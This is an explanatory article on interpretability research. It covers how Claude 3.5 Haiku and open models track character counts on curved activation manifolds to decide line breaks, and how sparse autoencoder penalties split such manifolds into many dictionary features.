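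A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't show how long the tokens are or where the margin is. In the study's main example, the text is 50 characters wide and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten, counting the space before it and the period after it, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

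To get this right, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

Gurnee and colleagues took a varied collection of prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones, each at the last word boundary within a chosen width. The widths ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line of a text, it predicted line breaks in the correct places with high probability.

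### Four descriptions of one count

The researchers started from an attribution graph, a diagram of how dictionary features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. Their dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million features. On the word "called" in the aluminum example, two active features seemed to track position in the line. One responded at about 35 to 55 characters and the other at about 45 to 65.

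To find the other features in the family, the researchers averaged each feature's activation at every character count. Ten features had smooth tuning curves and varied strongly with the count. Their curves overlap, so for most counts two features are active, much as neighboring place cells fire together. The curves also widen as the count increases, so the features distinguish small counts more finely than large ones. The tuning curves of number-sensitive neurons in animals widen in the same way.

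Gurnee and colleagues describe the count in three other ways as well:

- **A subspace.** They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance.
- **A curve in that subspace.** The averages form a twisting line. It looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the next three. The nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate of the count, and the length of the activation within the subspace gives its confidence, as in Olah's account of intensity.
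- **A set of 150 probes.** Each probe detects one count, and together they assign a probability to every possible count. Their typical error is about five characters, so the representation is somewhat blurred.

These descriptions agree well. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten dictionary features alone, the averages followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Ten features are enough to represent 150 counts because the two or three active at once combine to reach the points between their directions.

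A much simpler probe also works. One linear function of the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line. But a high R² requires only that the count rise fairly steadily in some direction, and it can do that on a curve. Consider points spaced evenly along a semicircle, at angles θ from 0 to π. The coordinate cos θ falls steadily from 1 to −1, and the other coordinate, sin θ, is no help to a linear probe because it rises and then falls symmetrically. The best linear prediction of θ therefore has

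$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\cos\theta)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\cos\theta)} = \frac{(2/\pi)^2}{(\pi^2/12)(1/2)} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986$$

although no part of a semicircle is straight. Karkada and colleagues showed something similar for years in word embeddings. A linear probe can recover the year from a set of sine and cosine waves, and it becomes more precise with each additional wave.

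### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the six-dimensional count subspace by setting that part of the activation to zero at one early layer. As a baseline, they did the same with random subspaces of the same size. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on Haiku's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

A subspace can hold several features in superposition, so ablating it may remove more than the researchers intend. The researchers consider this less likely here because nearly every token has a character count, and superposition works best for features that are usually absent. The ablation's narrow effect on line breaks supports this view.

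They also changed the count to specific values. Let *a* be the activation at the end of the aluminum prompt, and let $\mu_c$ be the average activation over all tokens with count *c*. The new activation was

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this at three neighboring early layers. To keep the prompt consistent, they also set the count at the previous word, "also", to six less than the new count at "called". Changing the activation only within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

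The substitution shows that later layers use the count represented in the subspace. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because the researchers moved activations between the averages for real counts, which would also work if those averages were arranged in many other ways.

### Why the curve ripples

A count has only one degree of freedom, so the model could store it along one direction, but nearby counts would be hard to distinguish. To distinguish 41 characters from 42, the model needs a gap between them larger than the noise. With the same gap between all 150 counts, the longest vector would have to be about 150 times as long as the shortest. Normalization would also erase most of these differences in length, as with GPT-2's position vectors, and the directions from the origin to points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees.

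At the other extreme, giving each count its own direction at right angles to all the others would take 150 dimensions and, as with the days of the week, lose the order. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise that uses only a few dimensions while keeping each count similar to its neighbors and different from the rest.

They work out the consequences for points on a circle, which is simpler than a line because it has no ends. Suppose many points are equally spaced around the circle, and each should have a vector of length 1 that is similar to its near neighbors' vectors and at right angles to all the others. Let *X* be the matrix of these desired cosine similarities. Each entry depends only on the angle between two points, so the eigenvectors of *X* are sines and cosines, as they were for the co-occurrence table of months.

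With one dimension per point, the vectors can reproduce *X* exactly. In five dimensions, the best approximation in the least-squares sense keeps only the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If similarity has a smooth, narrow peak, these are a constant, the sine and cosine waves that go around the circle once, and the pair that goes around twice. For a very narrow peak the five eigenvalues are nearly equal, so the point at angle φ has approximately the coordinates

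$$\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\varphi,\ \sqrt2\sin\varphi,\ \sqrt2\cos2\varphi,\ \sqrt2\sin2\varphi\right)$$

The cosine similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is then

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos2\Delta}{5}$$

| Angle between two points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 104° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

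The original similarities had one narrow peak and were zero elsewhere. The approximation has a wider peak, falls below zero, and then rises above it again, an oscillation that engineers call ringing. The faster pair of waves also bends the circle up and down, which produces the ripples in three-dimensional plots. In terms of superposition, ringing is the interference that comes from packing many vectors into too few dimensions.

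Haiku's representation has the same pattern. Vectors for nearby counts have positive similarity, vectors for counts farther apart have negative similarity, and the similarity becomes positive again at still larger distances. The pattern appears in the average activations, the 150 probes and the writing directions of the dictionary features. PCA can create waves on its own, but these similarities come from comparing the vectors directly, so the ringing isn't just an effect of PCA.

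Two further checks support the account. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract its six nearest neighbors on either side and repel the rest, and let the points settle. They formed a rippled curve, and the similarities between its points had two rings. In three dimensions the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the bent loops that Modell and colleagues found for colors and dates. Gurnee and colleagues also fitted sines and cosines to Haiku's actual curve. These captured at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, even though evenly spaced waves cannot reproduce the widening of the tuning curves.

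Over the first few layers, the probes for each count become more sharply tuned and the secondary rings become stronger. The theory predicts this, because a narrower peak requires a more tightly bent curve.

The rippled curve that Gurnee and colleagues call optimal is optimal only for the pattern of similarity they assumed. Their argument explains why a model under pressure to save dimensions would benefit from such a curve, but it doesn't establish that this pressure produced the curve during training. Karkada and colleagues derive the same kind of ripples from how often words occur together, and *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends that theory to other symmetries, including a spherical one for objects in the night sky. Word statistics don't obviously explain the ripples for character count, though, because the count isn't a word in the text and the model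 has to calculate it from the lengths of the preceding tokens.

### How attention heads build the curve

The calculation starts in the embeddings, which represent token lengths from 1 to 14 characters along a rippled loop. Attention heads in the first two layers then do most of the counting. According to Gurnee and colleagues, attention affects the character count four times as much as the MLP layers.

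A simplified head shows how attention can count characters. A head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the head gives a weight of 0.05 to each token since the last line break and the remaining weight to the line break itself. Suppose also that the line break contributes nothing to the output, and that every other token contributes a vector in one fixed direction, with a magnitude equal to the token's character count. The output then has a magnitude of 0.05 times the number of characters since the line break. After 20 tokens, no weight is left for the line break, so this head cannot count further.

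Haiku's heads divide up the line instead. One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the four to eight most recent tokens. While it attends to the line break, it shifts the model's estimate toward counts between 5 and 20 and away from counts between 30 and 80, because a line of so few tokens is unlikely to have more than 30 characters. After that, its default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads do the same with different starting points.

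The output of each of these first-layer heads lies almost along a straight ray, and only their sum is curved. One head can't produce the curve alone because its output is a weighted mixture of its inputs and can't be more curved than they are. Second-layer heads receive inputs that are already curved and use the first layer's estimate of the count to make a more precise one. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers raise this to 0.97.

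### Rotating the count onto the line width

The model also counts the characters between successive line breaks and represents each count at a line-break token. This gives it the widths of earlier lines, though Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how it combines them into one estimate of line width.

An attention head compares the count and the width using queries and keys. It multiplies the current token's activation by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and an earlier token's activation by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The inner product of the two is a score, and earlier tokens with higher scores receive more attention.

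Suppose that count *i* and width *k* lie on the same circle, which takes 200 characters to complete. If $W_Q$ rotates the count forward by the equivalent of five characters and $W_K$ leaves the width unchanged, the score is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(k - i - 5)}{200}\right)$$

The score is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. It peaks at 45 characters for a width of 50, and at 115 for a width of 120. A one-dimensional code cannot produce this peak, because its score would be proportional to *i* × *k*, which keeps rising as the line gets longer.

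Haiku has heads that work in this way, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. The researchers trained 150 probes for line width and compared them with the probes for character count. In the residual stream, each count was most similar to the equal width, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After one boundary head's matrices transformed both sets of probes, the highest similarities were close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

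The head's weights are better evidence for the curve than the substitution experiment. They line up one whole curve with another at a fixed offset, so they depend on how the counts are arranged, not just on which subspace holds them.

The sines and cosines also help explain why a linear map can do this. To move every point on the curve forward by an angle *s*, the map rotates the slowest pair of coordinates by *s*, the next pair by 2*s*, and so on. Most other rippled curves, including those from the simulation with attracting and repelling points, have no linear map that slides the curve along itself. Ringing creates some false matches between distant counts and widths, but attention depends exponentially on the scores, so the weaker matches receive little weight.

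**One boundary head is not enough.** Haiku has boundary heads in several layers, usually in groups of about three with different offsets. One head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of their outputs follows a two-dimensional curve on which the different numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there had to be others.

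This second representation encodes the number of characters remaining, and two principal components capture 92% of its variance. The researchers repeated their two interventions on it. Removing the two dimensions had a large effect only before line breaks, and substituting a different number of remaining characters changed whether the model broke the line in the aluminum prompt.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

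The boundary heads respond to the space left on the line, whatever the next word is. The model later compares that space with the next word's length. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature responds when the next word would overflow the line. Its two main inputs are a feature for the approaching boundary and another for saying "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues also found features that suppress the line break when the next word just fits.

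The researchers averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of remaining characters and for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lie in orthogonal subspaces and are only moderately curved. Adding one vector from each set therefore preserves both quantities. If *r* characters remain and the next token has *w* characters, the model should break the line when *w* > *r*. In a plot of all the sums, a single plane separates these cases from those in which the token fits.

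On real text, this plane separated places where a line break belonged from places where it did not with an AUC of 0.91. This means that it would rank a random place that needed a break above a random place that did not 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word, which a different geometry would not remove.

The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues did not report moving activations across the plane to see whether the prediction changed, and they used the actual next token instead of the model's own guess. They also acknowledge that the plane can't fully explain the step, because many words consist of several tokens.

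The researchers had more success using the early part of the mechanism to predict an error. Git, a program that tracks changes to code, uses the string "@@" as a marker, and a line's character count may need to start after it. Some of the counting heads attend to this marker as well as to the previous line break. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it had no such meaning, it drew the heads' attention and disrupted the model's line-break prediction.

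Most of the 180 two-character strings tried in the same places moderately reduced the probability of a line break from its original 0.79 and left it as the top prediction. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. This is good evidence that these heads control the count, but it doesn't test the shape of the curve.

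### Dictionary features and manifold as dual descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the dictionary features and the manifold are two descriptions of the same object. In the first, the count is a list of ten activations, and a boundary head operates through interactions between count features and width features. In the second, the count is a position on a curve, and the head rotates the curve. Either description determines the model's estimate, apart from the dictionary's reconstruction error.

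The claim is well supported for this curve, because the ten features rebuild the average activations closely and dictionaries of different sizes divide the curve in similar ways. But the two descriptions are not equally easy to obtain or understand. Nothing in the dictionary indicates that ten of its 10 million features belong together. To find that out, the researchers had to plot activations against the character count, which they could do only after suspecting that the count was the relevant variable. Describing the manifold directly would be much harder for a concept without an obvious numerical scale.

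The calculation is simpler to describe with the manifold than with separate features, because one rotation replaces many interactions between features. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of the feature description a "complexity tax".

### Tests in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on it. Several groups have instead looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models.

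T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often various models predicted the line breaks correctly. It also fitted linear probes at each layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
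| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 |

Size alone doesn't explain the results. The largest GPT-2 reached only 19.7%, far below the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech thinks differences in training data are a likely reason. The probe worked slightly better on the weaker of the two Pythia models, so a readable count is not enough for the task.

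In the models with clear signals, the averages for each count again formed a smooth curve. It was flatter than Haiku's, with three components covering about 94–98% of the variance. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the curve completed a turn in the first two components about every 155 characters, close to the width of the lines. This match is weak evidence about the models, because PCA on any smooth sequence of 150 positions can produce slowest waves about as long as the sequence. Even GPT-2, which did poorly at the task, had a fitted period of 177 characters.

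T-Tech also examined existing SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Many of the features that varied most with the count had hill-shaped tuning curves, with peaks spread across nearly the whole line. In Llama and Gemma, these features spanned a subspace that contained almost all of the curve. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so these results are descriptive.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix-like curve at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with three components covering 96.8% of the variance in the averages. Removing those three dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

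They then trained a small addition to the model's weights to move the activations toward an ideal helix, without training on the model's output. The average distance between predicted and correct line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

Two other results suggest that the model's errors were not due to an imprecise helix. Ordinary training improved the predictions more than training on the helix did, but it hardly changed the helix. The helix's fit to the ideal shape rose from an R² of 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after training on the helix itself. And when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error never fell below 12.9 characters. Training toward the helix must therefore have changed something else that helped. The location of the target shape within the model's representations still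 seems to matter, at least in their parallel experiment on adding months. Training toward circles in the planes that the model uses raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, while training toward circles in random planes lowered it to 28.4%.

#### Counting down to a target

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the comparison of two curves in another model and on other tasks. In one task, Llama 3.1 70B was asked to write a sentence of a given length ending in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in one layer read the target length from the prompt. One responds most strongly fairly early in the sentence, another from the middle, and the third just before the end, so their combined output grows as the target approaches.

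The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, each between delimiters, followed by a third string. The model predicted that the third string would be as long as the other two, and it stored their length at the closing delimiters. When the researchers replaced the activations there with ones from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end correspondingly earlier.

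In these heads, the target lengths in the keys and the current positions in the queries lie on similar curves. The curves match best where the position equals the target length. Haiku's boundary heads work in much the same way, except that they match each count to a slightly larger width. This makes it less likely that the mechanism is peculiar to Haiku or to line breaks, although two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study.

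#### Ordinal tasks with and without a clear curve

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested how far the result extends to other ordered quantities. They used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, and looked at the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a cell in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. For each quantity, they averaged the activations for every value and counted the principal components needed to cover 90% of the variance.

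| Quantity | Components needed | Best probe result on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table column | 1 | 98–99.6% correct |
| Indentation | 2–3 in the Gemma models, 1 in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 3–4 in the Gemma models, 1 in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B | 75–82% correct |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5, in no clear order | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

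They conclude that a quantity forms a clean one-dimensional manifold when the model can compute it from the token itself, and a more complicated shape when the task requires information from several positions or from a word's meaning. The SAE features in the Gemma models follow a similar pattern. Many bracket-depth features respond to particular depths, while the order-of-magnitude features have erratic tuning curves.

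The proposed explanation doesn't fit all the tasks well. A closing bracket can be the same token at depth 2 and at depth 7, and the separator between table cells looks the same in every column, so the model still needs the preceding text to track depth or column.

The results are also hard to compare with the curve in Haiku, because counting principal components measures the ambient dimension, not the intrinsic one. Haiku's count has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but needs six components to cover 95% of the variance. A quantity that needs only one component lies close to a straight line, so it does not replicate the rippled curve. For bracket depth, most of the variance may separate text outside brackets from text inside them rather than track depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 is far from the others, while those for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction.

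The shape found for positions in a table can depend on the model or the method. Gurnee and colleagues plotted probes for table rows and columns in Haiku and found ringing and a baseball-seam curve for both. But Bassi and Tomar found that the averages for columns lay almost on a line in all three of their models.

Bassi and Tomar also looked for attention heads that transform these shapes. Their "twist score" is 1 minus the correlation between the distances among the averages in the residual stream and the distances among the same averages after a head has turned them into queries. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. The Qwen heads that scored highest kept the indentation levels in order. For order of magnitude, Qwen also had a high score, 0.72, but its heads scrambled the order, so a high score doesn't imply that a head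 is doing anything useful with the manifold. A low score also doesn't rule out the mechanism in Haiku, because a pure rotation preserves all distances and would score 0.

Finally, they swapped the three main directions for each quantity between tokens with different values. Linear probes then did much worse, and for indentation in Gemma-2-2B their accuracy fell from 93% to 43%. Swapping random directions usually made almost no difference. This confirms that the three main directions contain the information that the probes use. Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the swaps changed what the models wrote, so their experiments don't show whether the models use these shapes.

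## How a sparsity penalty divides a curve among many features

The ten dictionary features that share the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku are an example of fragmentation, where many dictionary features split up one manifold. Features tile a manifold when each responds to a limited region of it, as these do. The opposite is capture, where one small fixed group of features spans the whole manifold. SAEs trained on language models usually learn a mixture of the two, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. The training loss favors tiling, and a circle is the simplest case that shows why.

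### A circle divided among N directions

Suppose every activation lies on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has *N* writing directions spaced evenly around it, so that neighbors are an angle δ = 2π/*N* apart. Suppose also that only one dictionary feature can be active at a time. If a point lies at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best activation is cos φ, and the squared error is sin² φ. Since φ ranges from −δ/2 to δ/2, the mean squared error is

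$$\frac{1}{\delta}\int_{-\delta/2}^{\delta/2}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi = \frac12 - \frac{\sin\delta}{2\delta}$$

For small δ this is about δ²/12, so doubling the number of directions cuts the error to a quarter.

If two neighboring features can be active together, they can reconstruct every point exactly. A point at an angle φ past one direction needs sin(δ − φ)/sin δ of that direction and sin φ/sin δ of the next. The sum of these two activations is the L1 cost:

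$$\frac{\cos(\delta/2-\varphi)}{\cos(\delta/2)}$$

It is 1 when the point lies on a direction and rises to 1/cos(δ/2) halfway between two directions.

| Directions *N* | Mean squared error, one active | Average L1 cost, two active | Worst L1 cost, two active | Cosine similarity of neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

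As *N* grows, the error and the L1 penalty both keep falling, while neighboring features become nearly identical and each covers less of the circle.

Two signed coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, also describe the circle exactly. Because SAE activations can't be negative, an SAE needs four dictionary features to represent these coordinates, one for each end of each axis. This is the table's *N* = 4 row with two active features. A person would probably find this arrangement easiest to understand, since four features capture the whole circle. But two features are active at every angle except the four that lie on an axis, where only one is active, and the activations add up to 1.27 on average.

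Finer tiling lowers the loss only slightly under an L1 penalty. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the lowest possible loss is about 0.122 for four directions and 0.0975 for infinitely many. Finer tiling lowers the loss more under an L0 penalty, because the loss is 2λ with two active features but only λ plus a small error with one. At λ = 0.1, ten evenly spaced directions are enough for one active feature to give a lower loss than two at every point on the circle.

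Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on this circle. As they increased the number of dictionary features from 4 to 8 to 24, each feature was active on a shorter arc. The loss fell only slightly, but it kept falling until dozens of features shared the circle.

### A complete basis is not the cheapest dictionary

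The same thing happens in more dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, considered a *d*-dimensional feature whose values cover a whole sphere of radius *t*. They started with a dictionary that contains an orthonormal basis for the feature's subspace, allowed signed activations, and assumed that these always take their best possible values. They proved that if λ is less than *t*/√*d*, adding any other direction in that subspace strictly lowers the L1-penalized loss, even though it doesn't expand what the dictionary can represent.

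This happens because L1 shrinks activations. In Dalili and Mahdavi's version of the loss, which halves the squared error, each activation on a basis direction ends up λ too small. For a point midway between two basis directions in a plane, the reconstruction falls short by λ along both, so the leftover error is a vector of length λ√2 along the diagonal. A new feature on the diagonal initially reduces the error term by λ√2 per unit of activation and increases the penalty by only λ.

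They also showed that a basis padded with spare copies of its own directions is not a stable solution, because rotating a copy by an arbitrarily small amount lowers the loss. Training in small steps can therefore move from capture toward tiling, at least if the encoder can find the right activations.

Another of their results doesn't depend on L1. Suppose at most *k* dictionary features can be active for one *d*-dimensional feature, with *k* less than *d*, and the feature's values fill at least a patch of the sphere. The number of directions needed to keep the error below ε everywhere then grows at least as fast as

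$$\left(\frac{t}{\epsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

For a three-dimensional feature with one active direction, halving the error takes about four times as many directions. Once the number of active directions *k* reaches the feature's dimension *d*, a signed basis of *d* directions represents the feature with zero error.

This applies to TopK SAEs too, but how many of the *k* active features are available for one manifold depends on what else the token contains. Dalili and Mahdavi tested TopK SAEs on synthetic activations, though they didn't prove that TopK training must fragment a manifold. They counted the dictionary features that accounted for 90% of each known feature's reconstruction. Four-dimensional features took about 8. Sixteen-dimensional features took 31.8 on average when 64 dictionary features could be active at once, but 646.8 when only 32 could. The low counts are about twice the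 dimension, which is the size of a basis when activations can't be negative. The lower limit fragmented the large features but not the small ones, and it also made reconstruction worse.

### Common manifolds and rare concepts

Near-duplicate features are a problem mainly because dictionaries are limited in size. A feature that covers one more slice of a common circle can't represent a rare concept. Michaud and colleagues asked how much of a dictionary would go to common manifolds as the dictionary grew.

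They adapted a model of neural network scaling from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. In Brill's model, a network divides its capacity among many separate data manifolds, and the best division gives more capacity to the larger ones. Michaud and colleagues replaced capacity with dictionary features. They assumed that each dictionary feature serves only one of the language model's features, and that these features occupy orthogonal subspaces. The total loss is then a sum:

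$$\mathcal L = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature *i* occurs, $n_i$ is the number of dictionary features assigned to it, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains on it. Real SAEs violate both assumptions to some extent, as the paper acknowledges.

If every feature is either present or absent, one dictionary feature is enough to represent each, and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary of size *N* therefore covers the *N* most common features. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total frequency of the features left out falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, and so does the part of the loss that a larger dictionary can remove. In this case, each feature added to an SAE represents a new concept, as researchers hope.

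Now suppose every feature is a manifold whose loss falls gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more dictionary feature must lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. That amount is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

What happens as *N* grows depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

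- **β greater than α.** The sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ over all ranks has no limit, so rarer features together keep a substantial share of the dictionary. The number of features found grows in proportion to *N*, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.
- **β less than α.** The sum converges, so the most common features take a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. The number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$.

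With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, γ is 1.2, and the ten most common manifolds take up about 44% of a very large dictionary. A dictionary 1,000 times larger finds only about 316 times as many features.

Michaud and colleagues also ran a simulation in which only the most common feature was a manifold. All the others were either present or absent, with α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million dictionary features found only 3 million of the features in the data and used nearly all its remaining dictionary features on the manifold.

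A short calculation gives about the same number. At the best allocation, the last dictionary feature on the manifold must be worth as much as the rarest concept found, so $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)} = i^{-1.5}$. With *n* close to 100 million and β = 0.05, *i* is about 2.9 million. The manifold's share of the dictionary depends heavily on β. If β were 2, the manifold would take only about 12,600 dictionary features and leave almost all of the 100 million for other concepts.

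### Estimating β from the number of dimensions

The circle calculation suggests a value for β. With one active feature per point, the squared error fell as δ², where δ is the width of a tile. On a manifold with *D* intrinsic dimensions, the number of tiles needed grows as $\delta^{-D}$. The error therefore falls as

$$\delta^2 \propto N^{-2/D}$$

so β is about 2/*D*. Here *D* leaves out intensity, since a dictionary feature can handle that by changing its activation. Halving the width of the tiles takes twice as many of them on a curve, but 128 times as many on a seven-dimensional manifold.

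This agrees with the bound of Dalili and Mahdavi, in which the number of directions for *k* = 1 grows as $(t/\epsilon)^{d-1}$, since a sphere in *d* dimensions has *D* = *d* − 1. It is also a special case of the rule that Brill used, in which loss falls as $n^{-c/D}$, where *c* is at least 2 for an approximation made of constant pieces and at least 4 for linear pieces. Combining several neighboring features can thus reduce the reconstruction error faster, but the L1 penalty still improves at the slower rate. On the circle, the penalty's average excess over 1 shrinks as δ²/12, like the squared error with one active feature.

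**The measured slopes are much lower than the formula predicts.** In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues describe ReLU SAEs trained on hollow spheres of various dimensions. The largest dictionaries had at least 10,000 features. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the loss fell with a slope of about 0.05. The formula predicts between 0.25 and 0.4, depending on whether those dimensions are intrinsic or ambient.

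Much of the gap probably comes from the L1 penalty, which adds a loss that finer tiling cannot remove. Even a dictionary feature that points exactly at the activation incurs this penalty. At λ = 0.1, which the paper used for these spheres, that leaves a loss of 0.0975. For a sphere in eight dimensions, a basis of 16 dictionary features brings the loss to about 0.21. If the excess over 0.0975 shrinks as $N^{-2/7}$ from there, the total loss is about 0.166 with 100 features and 0.116 with 10,000. Fitting a power law to those two values gives an exponent of about 0.08, close to what the paper measured.

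*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about SAEs in general: a fit that ignores a floor in the loss underestimates how fast the rest of the loss falls. A constant floor also doesn't change the best allocation, which depends only on how much each additional dictionary feature reduces the loss. 2/*D* is therefore a better value for the allocation model than 0.05, if training comes close to the best solution. With 2/7 in the simulation, the SAE would find between 14 and 15 million concepts instead of 3 million, but most of the dictionary would still go to one manifold.

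Zaher and colleagues also give some evidence that dimension matters in the way the formula suggests. They built 150 artificial manifolds with different intrinsic dimensions and amounts of curvature, then trained TopK SAEs of five sizes on each. Among curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with dictionary size, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained with the largest dictionary. These SAEs had 32 active features per point, so the experiment does not directly test the formula for one active feature.

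**Estimates of α are also uncertain.** Michaud and colleagues sorted the dictionary features of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public set trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they were active. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in the paper's notation the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. A negative α would put the SAEs in the good regime for any positive β, but these slopes are not reliable evidence of that, because tiling splits one feature's occurrences among many dictionary features and so distorts the measured frequencies.

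The paper's other estimate, which it calls highly speculative, assumes that language models improve with size because they learn increasingly rare features. Published exponents for that improvement give an α of 0.07 or 0.34.

A manifold with *D* intrinsic dimensions causes trouble when 2/*D* is less than α. That takes at least 29 dimensions if α is 0.07, six if α is 0.34, and three even if α is 0.7. A curve such as the weekday circle or the character count has a β of about 2, well above every estimate of α. Curves may still take up more dictionary features than researchers would like, but they are unlikely to crowd out most rare concepts. The greater risk comes from common features with many intrinsic dimensions, which researchers know much less about. Michaud and colleagues were also unsure what happens on manifolds that ripple through many extra dimensions, as the character count does.

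### When the radius varies

The hollow spheres leave out variation in intensity, which spreads activations over many distances from the origin, as in the weekday cone. When Michaud and colleagues spread the points over radii from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs stopped tiling early. The loss leveled off at about 2*d* dictionary features for a feature with *d* ambient dimensions. These dictionary features probably form a basis with a positive and a negative direction for each axis. JumpReLU SAEs did the same. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against the bad regime.

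The result is surprising because Dalili and Mahdavi's proof implies that additional directions should lower the loss at all of those radii. But the proof assumes the best possible activations, which a real encoder may be unable to produce. A dictionary feature needs a threshold to respond only near its own direction. Suppose the threshold is 0.966 and the reading direction has length 1. The feature is then active within 15° of its direction at radius 1, within about 61° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. No fixed threshold gives a narrow tile at every radius, the same difficulty that Olah and Batson's toy networks had in 2023. If this explanation is right, the encoder causes the early plateau, and the loss still favors tiling.

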